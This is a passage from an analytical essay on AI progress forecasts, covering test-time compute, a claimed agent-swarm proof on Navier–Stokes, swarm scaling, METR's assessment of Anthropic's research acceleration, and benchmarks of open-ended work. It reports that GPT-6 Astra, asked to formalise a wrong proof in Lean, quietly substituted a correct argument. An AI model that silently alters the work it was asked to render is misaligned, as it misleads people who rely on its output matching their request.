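| 40% | 56% | 71% |
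| 80% | 76% | 71% |

The limit depends on how well the model recognises its own mistakes, which training can change. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. With longer reasoning, the untrained model's accuracy collapsed, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning became erratic without clearly improving. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless thinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. So the decline isn't inevitable, but even the improved model did best with a couple of sentences of reasoning, far less than the amount that helps in mathematics.

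### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most extreme use of test-time compute so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims that it does not, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can form a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. This claim corresponds to two of the four statements in the official description of the problem, and proving any one of the four would settle it.

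OpenAI describes the work roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It gave separate groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof and those that called for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
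4. It used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. It also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the work.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof.

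The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages to solve Navier–Stokes, and wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so its real cost is unknown.

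If 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 13 million, at about 41 a second. One agent at that speed would have needed about 100 years to write them all. The total is large because so many agents worked in parallel, and the output per agent is within the range of budgets that AISI used.

Outsiders have only partly verified the result. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Soon afterwards, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it.

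A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they don't match. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. They say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they don't claim that the written proof is correct or incorrect.

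A model can easily produce a Lean proof that doesn't match the argument it was given. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ – x² – x + 1 is never negative when x is at least –1, and asked for a Lean version. The model replaced the proof's wrong factorisation with the right one, and Lean accepted the result, although the original argument was wrong.

Mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof two months after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. Lean also can't confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, so people have to check that. (The same article reports a separate claim from November by Levent Alpöge and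 Tristan Buckmaster, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had reported checking that their code states the right problem.)

The theorem is thus probably true, but as of late November 2026 no one seems to have finished independently verifying the written proof. This matters fairly little for judging what AI can do, since a valid Lean proof of the right statement would be just as impressive.

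It is much harder to say how much of the success came from test-time compute. OpenAI used a model it considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its staff chose where to direct the agents, and it hasn't published a comparison with fewer agents. OpenAI also started after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose work prompted the rumours, had been using OpenAI's products. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of those products helped improve its models.

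### What another agent adds

Developers used to make agents cooperate mostly by giving them detailed instructions and fixed roles. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that this wouldn't last. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and rewards them for reaching goals together. Sharing a task also helps because each agent can handle only a limited amount of text at a time. But in a large group, groupthink can lead every agent to pursue the same mistaken idea.

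Ord treats swarms of agents as another form of longer thinking. Clark (2026) summarises his analysis in *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents has the same effect as letting one agent write 3 to 5 times as many tokens. For n times as many agents, the equivalent is n^λ times as many tokens, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

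If Ord's rule held for as many as 10,000 agents, together they would do as well as one agent thinking for about 80 to 600 times as long. One agent would then have needed between ten months and six years to match the 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes. To get the answer within a week, OpenAI would have paid for many times more tokens than that agent would have used. But this extrapolates Ord's rule a long way, and a single agent might never have reached the answer if its performance levelled off first.

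Naam is more pessimistic. In October 2026 he argued that extra agents help solve many problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic or even weaker returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents brings at most the same gain as the last.

He contrasts this with the assumptions in models of AI-driven research. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume in their illustration that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. As evidence of a weaker effect, Naam cites OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The table converts each figure into a power law and extends it to a 10,000-fold increase:

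| Estimate or assumption | Effect of doubling the input | Effect of 10,000 times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: speed of software progress | 2.6× | about 330,000× |
| Davidson and Eth: research papers | 2× | 10,000× |
| Ord: equivalent thinking by one agent | 1.4–1.6× | about 80–600× |
| OpenAI's experience: experiments | 1.07× | about 2.5× |

The rows measure different outputs, so they don't contradict each other directly. The last row is also a weak guide to what agents can discover, because researchers need chips to run experiments and more tokens may have gone into making each experiment better. Ord and Naam could both be right. If a test score rises with the logarithm of thinking time, and ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as much thinking, then each tenfold increase in agents adds about 50–70% of the points that ten times as much thinking would add. Each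 tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so the return is logarithmic in Naam's sense.

Clark, by contrast, thinks Ord's values of λ for AI agents, which were higher than Ord had hoped, could make an intelligence explosion more likely. Naam grants that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better methods of cooperation could change the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues similarly that progress in research generally depends partly on how quickly people learn to use more effort at once. Measurements of agents never trained to cooperate may therefore be a poor guide to the agents of 2027. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's post, doubts that the returns to swarms matter much while models keep improving.

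### Early capabilities at a high price

Heavy spending can show a capability years before most people can afford it. How many years depends on how far the first price is above a useful one, and on how fast the price falls. With Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given task drops 5 to 10 times a year, the delay is:

| First price, relative to a useful one | If costs fall 10× a year | If costs fall 5× a year |
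|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 100× | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000× | 3 years | 4.3 years |
| 10,000× | 4 years | 5.7 years |

At those rates, a proof that cost $6.5 million in September 2026 would cost $1,000 sometime between mid-2030 and early 2032. Nobody has measured whether costs fall that quickly for work this difficult, so these dates are only an illustration.

A timeline therefore has to specify a price as well as a capability. A system that could do almost all cognitive tasks at $1 million per task would arguably meet the definition of AGI, but companies wouldn't use it for routine work. Test-time compute brings forward the first demonstration of a capability much more than the date when AI becomes cheaper than a skilled worker. Results on the medical benchmark also suggest that more compute barely helps on some tasks, so it doesn't bring every demonstration forward.

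Expensive AI systems may have their largest effect in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it is clearly willing to spend amounts that few employers would. If this spending leads to better training methods, or to solutions that developers can distil into the next model, an expensive capability in 2027 could lead to cheaper ones sooner than the usual fall in prices implies.

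## Whether these are three reasons or one

People who describe pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking as trends converging on AGI often treat them as three separate reasons for a short timeline. If they were separate, the forecast would still hold even if one or two of them failed. Whether they are separate depends on how much each method's gains rely on the other two, and on how many things could stop all three at once.

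### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

Ord tried to split the advantage of a reasoning model into a part that comes from reinforcement learning itself and a part that comes from writing more tokens. He needed both a reasoning model and the model it started from. Few such pairs are public, so he used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. His method has four steps:

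1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on a benchmark against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, for several thinking budgets.
2. Draw the straight line that fits these scores.
3. Read off the score that the line gives at the number of tokens Claude 3.6 Sonnet wrote. The gap between that and Claude 3.6 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from reinforcement learning with thinking held fixed.
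4. Credit the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

He did this for GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH (a set of high-school competition problems), and a practice version of the AIME exam.

| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
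| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the extra 28 points required up to 30 times as many tokens. A straight line probably exaggerates the split on the AIME problems, but Ord says longer thinking still accounts for more of the gain with any S-shaped curve.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord reused, had found that the gain was split roughly evenly between reinforcement learning and test-time compute. They estimated how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one, and their central estimate for the Claude pair was about 10 times. They separated the two parts by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each.

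Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so Ho and Berg counted some of the gain from longer thinking as a gain from training. On MATH, Ord's line rises by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points, as much as reinforcement learning adds on its own. Ord's correction seems methodologically right, but both ways of dividing the gains depend on one pair of models from early 2025 and on a guess about how Anthropic made them. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model, reinforcement learning contributed even less than Ord estimated.

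### Why the two gains don't simply add up

The more serious objection, about what the percentages mean, is that Claude 3.6 Sonnet could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use such long reasoning. Reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use it, as Ord himself says.

Suppose that the older model would have gained only 2 points on MATH from 30 times as many tokens. (This figure is invented.) The total improvement is 34 points either way, but the credit depends on which change comes first:

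| Order of the changes | Credit to reinforcement learning | Credit to longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, then longer thinking | 6 points | 28 points |
| Longer thinking, then reinforcement learning | 32 points | 2 points |

Longer thinking gets 82% of the credit in the first row and 6% in the second. Most of the gain comes from the combination, and no calculation can assign it to one method alone. The order Ord uses makes sense for his purpose, because he wants to know how much of the improvement users pay for with every answer, but it doesn't show that longer thinking would have produced 82% of the improvement without the training.

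For long chains of thought, reinforcement learning and test-time compute are closer to one reason than two. Repeated attempts depend less on reinforcement learning, since Yue's team found that base models gained a great deal from them without it.

Pretraining is more separate from the other two, but still connected to them. A better base model gains more from reinforcement learning, and a reasoning model's checked solutions can help train the next base model.

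Later models might show a different split. Ord would like to know how another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would move the line. It could raise the score at every reasoning length, or mostly let the model reason for even longer. Outsiders can't easily find out, because each new public model also includes its developer's other improvements.

### Shared chips, money and researchers

The three methods also compete for compute. A developer that gives more chips to a pretraining run has fewer for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. A larger model also increases the compute that the other two methods need. If it uses four times as many parameters for each token, it needs about four times as much compute to write one, so the same amount of compute allows about a quarter of the thinking. On the slope that Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, that reduction lowers the AIME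 score by about 18 points. The larger model is worth using only if it is good enough to make up for this loss. Ord partly attributes pretraining's slump to the cost of running very large models.

Researchers are scarce too, and lack of time was one of Epoch AI's explanations for GPT-5's smaller training run.

All three methods depend on the same investors and customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, without Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue means more money for compute, and therefore for every method. If customers stopped spending more, every method would suffer. (The limits on chips and power are common to all three as well.)

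But shared resources also make the forecast more robust in one respect, because developers can move chips from one method to another. When the returns to pretraining disappointed them, they could shift the same compute to reinforcement learning within months. Sharing therefore protects progress if one method fails, but leaves it exposed to anything that cuts off the chips or the money.

### Three drivers at 70%

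Suppose scaling, reinforcement learning and test-time compute each have a 70% chance of continuing to produce large gains for the next few years. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so the chance that at least one continues is about 97%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an event that stops all three, such as a collapse in funding, a war that cuts off chips from Taiwan or a long pause for safety. To keep the overall chance for each method at 70%, each must have an 87.5% chance of continuing if the event doesn't happen, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The chance that at least one continues is then

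0.8 × (1 – 0.125³) = 79.8%.

The chance that all three methods fail has risen from less than 3% to about 20%, although none of them has become less likely to continue. The table also includes the case in which the three always succeed or fail together.

| What continues | Independent | 20% chance of a shared shock | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method | 97% | 80% | 70% |
| At least two | 78% | 77% | 70% |
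| All three | 34% | 54% | 70% |

Someone who thinks any one method is enough should therefore worry about the shared risks. If AGI needs all three, sharing risks instead raises the chance of success. The chance that all three succeed is 34% if they are independent and 54% with the shared shock, because methods that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together.

Todd's argument that one method takes over from another fits the first row, at least on whether some progress continues. But the methods also depend on each other, which points towards the last row. With poor base models, reinforcement learning reaches its ceiling sooner, and without reinforcement learning, most long chains of thought would waste tokens. The truth is probably somewhere between these two rows, and the shared shock makes the least difference in the middle row.

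One surviving method may also not be enough to keep up the old pace. Suppose each method adds 5 ECI points a year while it continues and nothing once it fails. Each method has a 70% chance of continuing in every column of the table, so the expected total is always 10.5 points a year, but the spread differs. If the methods are independent, there is a 3% chance of no progress and a 34% chance of the full 15 points. With the shared shock, these chances rise to 20% and 54%. A forecaster who takes the common risks seriously should therefore widen their timeline, putting more probability on both early and late dates, but not necessarily make it later.

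None of these percentages is an estimate. Nobody has a good way to measure how strongly the three methods depend on each other, partly because developers have only used all three together since 2024.

### What changed in 2024

The best evidence that the methods had a joint effect is that progress sped up around the time they were combined. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index made from several mathematics benchmarks. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, quotes Epoch AI as saying that the rate of improvement at the frontier nearly doubled on the ECI in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year (doubling in a little over three and a half months), up from about threefold before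 2024 (doubling in about seven and a half months).

Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well they predicted held-back data. On the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did better than the alternatives, including a curve that keeps getting steeper. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The pattern therefore looks more like a single shift to a faster rate than like self-reinforcing progress.

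However, the timing doesn't quite fit, because Popst's account puts the ECI's speedup before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. He says the speedup began at least 18 months before AI coding tools started to help researchers, which he dates to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Those came out in September 2025, so the speedup would have begun by about March 2024.

A one-off jump may explain the difference. Suppose the index rose 8 points a year before o1 and 15 points a year afterwards, and that o1 also brought an immediate gain of 3 points. Someone who describes this with two straight lines that have to meet will find that they meet where

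8t = 3 + 15t,

with t in years after o1. The answer is –3/7, or about five months before o1 existed. An apparent turning point in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the cause. It is also compatible with an unusually slow year after GPT-4, or with an improvement that began before o1, and the dates alone can't distinguish between them.

Forecasters can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking either, since the two arrived in the same models. They have seen one change in the pace of progress with several possible causes, which is much weaker evidence than three trends that each sped up independently.

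The timing rules out AI coding tools as the cause of the speed-up, which began more than a year before the tools were useful. Like Josh You, Popst suspects that the fast pace was temporary because the newer methods started from so little compute. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The clearest evidence on whether the pace has slowed comes from inside Anthropic.

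### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

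*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the public version. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

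METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate before then:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
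| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The figure for all developers, from Bot Mutiny, deserves as much attention as the 1.9. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other developers' scores are presumably less reliable. A third possibility is that Anthropic did speed up more than the other developers.

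Much of the evidence comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. Newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

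This speed-up is different from the one in 2024. METR's overall estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic released its first reasoning model during that slower period, so the baseline already includes the arrival of reasoning models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, so part of the doubling could be a recovery.

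### What caused the second speed-up

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the mechanism Todd and Ord both start from, did not cause Anthropic's extra progress. Training compute could still have contributed as much as it used to, because the finding is only about the source of the extra progress.

METR attributes a majority of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Bot Mutiny gives its guess as perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have reached about 1.18 without AI. If the pace actually rose only to 1.4, it would have reached 1.08 without AI. METR calls its judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

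Those other causes could include spending that doesn't count as training compute. Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, which could pay for more experiments, more staff, and more training environments built by experts. A developer can also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow any faster. METR had figures for headcount and several kinds of compute, so it could examine some of these explanations. Outsiders can't see how it weighed them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

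Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

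The public evidence for the 80% is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

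### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows, here with Todd's growth rates:

1. Twice the pace means two years of twelvefold growth in effective compute in a single year, or 12² = 144-fold.
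2. If compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to supply the other 36-fold. Threefold annual growth would take about 3.3 years to do that, so algorithmic progress has to be 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times.
3. Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace with the same chips then takes 9 times as much labour.
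4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, it takes still more labour to keep going at the new rate, perhaps 10 times in all.

She means researchers who each do ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match adds little support because those polls are so weak.

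The third step matters most. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, tripling algorithmic progress would take 3³ = 27 times as much labour, far more than even the staff claim. Something other than AI assistance would then have to explain much of the speed-up. So a forecaster who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck should doubt either METR's 80% or the doubling.

If Cotra is roughly right, the three methods now also share AI assistance. The same models help researchers filter pretraining text, build environments for reinforcement learning and test ways for agents to cooperate, so a better model from any one method can speed up work on all of them. This raises the chance that they succeed together, and several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading METR's assessment. It also gives the methods another way to fail together, because a developer that had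 to stop using its best agents internally, for instance after a security incident, would lose much of the extra speed in all three at once.

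## Whether the gains carry over to open-ended work

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on scores from well-specified tests. Most of the trends that forecasters extrapolate are also based on such scores. The skills that models learn on well-specified tasks may not fully carry over to work that no program can check. Researchers have measured how well models do this kind of work, both on benchmark tasks that leave a few details unspecified and in the daily work of AI companies.

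A timeline depends on both how far behind models are on open-ended work and how fast they are improving at it. Suppose agents can do ten-hour tasks when the work is tidy but only one-hour tasks when it is messy. If both lengths double every four months, messy work stays about 13 months behind, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. A forecaster could then add about a year to the date. If the length of the messy tasks doubles only every eight months, agents need more than two years to reach ten hours on them. By then, the length of the tidy tasks they can do will have grown a hundredfold, and the gap will still be widening.

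### Messier tasks and stricter judges

In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so METR found no sign that performance on messy work was falling further behind.

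Even the messiest of these tasks, however, were fairly tidy, and none had more than half of the 16 properties. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require using a limited resource efficiently, and very few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't do the tidy version of a task is unlikely to manage the messy one. But he is right that the similar pace of improvement may not extend to much messier work.

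In August 2025, METR also had people judge code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 18 tasks from real software projects. The code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. It typically had problems that a project's own tests don't detect: missing documentation, too few tests and code that was hard to read.

A larger comparison in 2026 used SWE-bench, the test of fixing real software bugs. The projects' maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, citing code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that scores 70% on the tests would solve only about 35% of the problems to the maintainers' satisfaction. These figures probably overstate the shortfall, because the agents, unlike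 human programmers, had no chance to revise their changes in response to the maintainers' comments.

### METR's judgement tasks of November 2026

METR's report of 20 November 2026 covers much longer tasks and tasks that depend on judgement. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays an account in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

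The results on judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to forecasts in which AI takes over that research. Unlike most jobs, the task also requires ideas that METR's specialist staff haven't already had, and a freelancer might do badly at it too. When every model scores zero, the scores also don't show whether the newest model came much closer than its predecessor.

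Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Professional and freelance work

GDPval, which OpenAI released on 25 September 2025, tests models on work that programs can't easily grade, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own solutions. Other professionals in the same field then compared the model's work with the human's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of the comparisons. Scores have since risen very fast, with OpenAI reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March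 2026.

The tasks are still tidier than most jobs. Each one provides every detail the model needs, whereas finding the relevant details takes up much of a real job, as SemiAnalysis objects in its own benchmark report. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* adds another of its criticisms, that human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a selected set of tasks. If there are only two possible verdicts and the graders make independent mistakes, each grader is then right about 82% of the time:

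0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71.

With graders this unreliable, a single comparison is weak evidence, but an average over many comparisons can still show progress, as long as the graders don't all prefer the same superficial features.

In autumn 2025, the best models won or tied almost half their comparisons on GDPval, but results were much lower when a model had to deliver a whole project. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published that October, contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

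Messiness explains only part of the difference. Many of the freelance projects involve files that models handled badly at the time, such as video and 3D drawings, and a client can reject a project because of one corrupted file. A 2025 score is also a poor guide to performance in late 2026, because GDPval scores had risen so much by March.

SemiAnalysis released a more recent test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including security, biology, software, law and finance, and places the model in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours per task. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of its attempts, with three attempts per task and every field weighted equally. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

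SemiAnalysis notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores on the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Part of the shortfall therefore reflects what developers allow their models to do. A strict pass mark can also hide partial success. If a task requires ten facts and the model finds each with 80% probability, it finds all ten only 11% of the time, even though it usually finds most of them.

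### Two unpublished research questions

Research is harder to judge than professional work because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues tested it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' work.

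The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis's team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

The study separates the checkable part of research from the rest more clearly than any benchmark. The agents could write and run the experiments, but they didn't turn them into work that an expert would accept. But two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that produced acceptable research 70% of the time would fail both about 9% of the time. Both models also now have stronger successors.

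### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how well agents do the work their own researchers give them, and OpenAI first published such figures on 6 September 2026. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

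In November, OpenAI added figures for work that agents completed on their own. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates differ greatly between kinds of work. Some of these figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

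| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication in general | 69% |
| Analysis in general | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

How easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain the results. Agents did far worse at writing code for serving models than at answering a colleague's question, even though the code is easier to test. Such code has to work with a large internal system that the agent doesn't know well, and a small mistake can break it. Tasks also differ in length, and the table doesn't separate the effect of length from that of checkability.

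An agent can be useful even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the task takes just under two hours on average. Delegating saves time as long as checking takes less than about 83 minutes (0.46 × 3 hours). OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth having. A survey asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

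OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Those who worked on later training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

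Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it shows how well Google's agents did but not how fast they were improving.

### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

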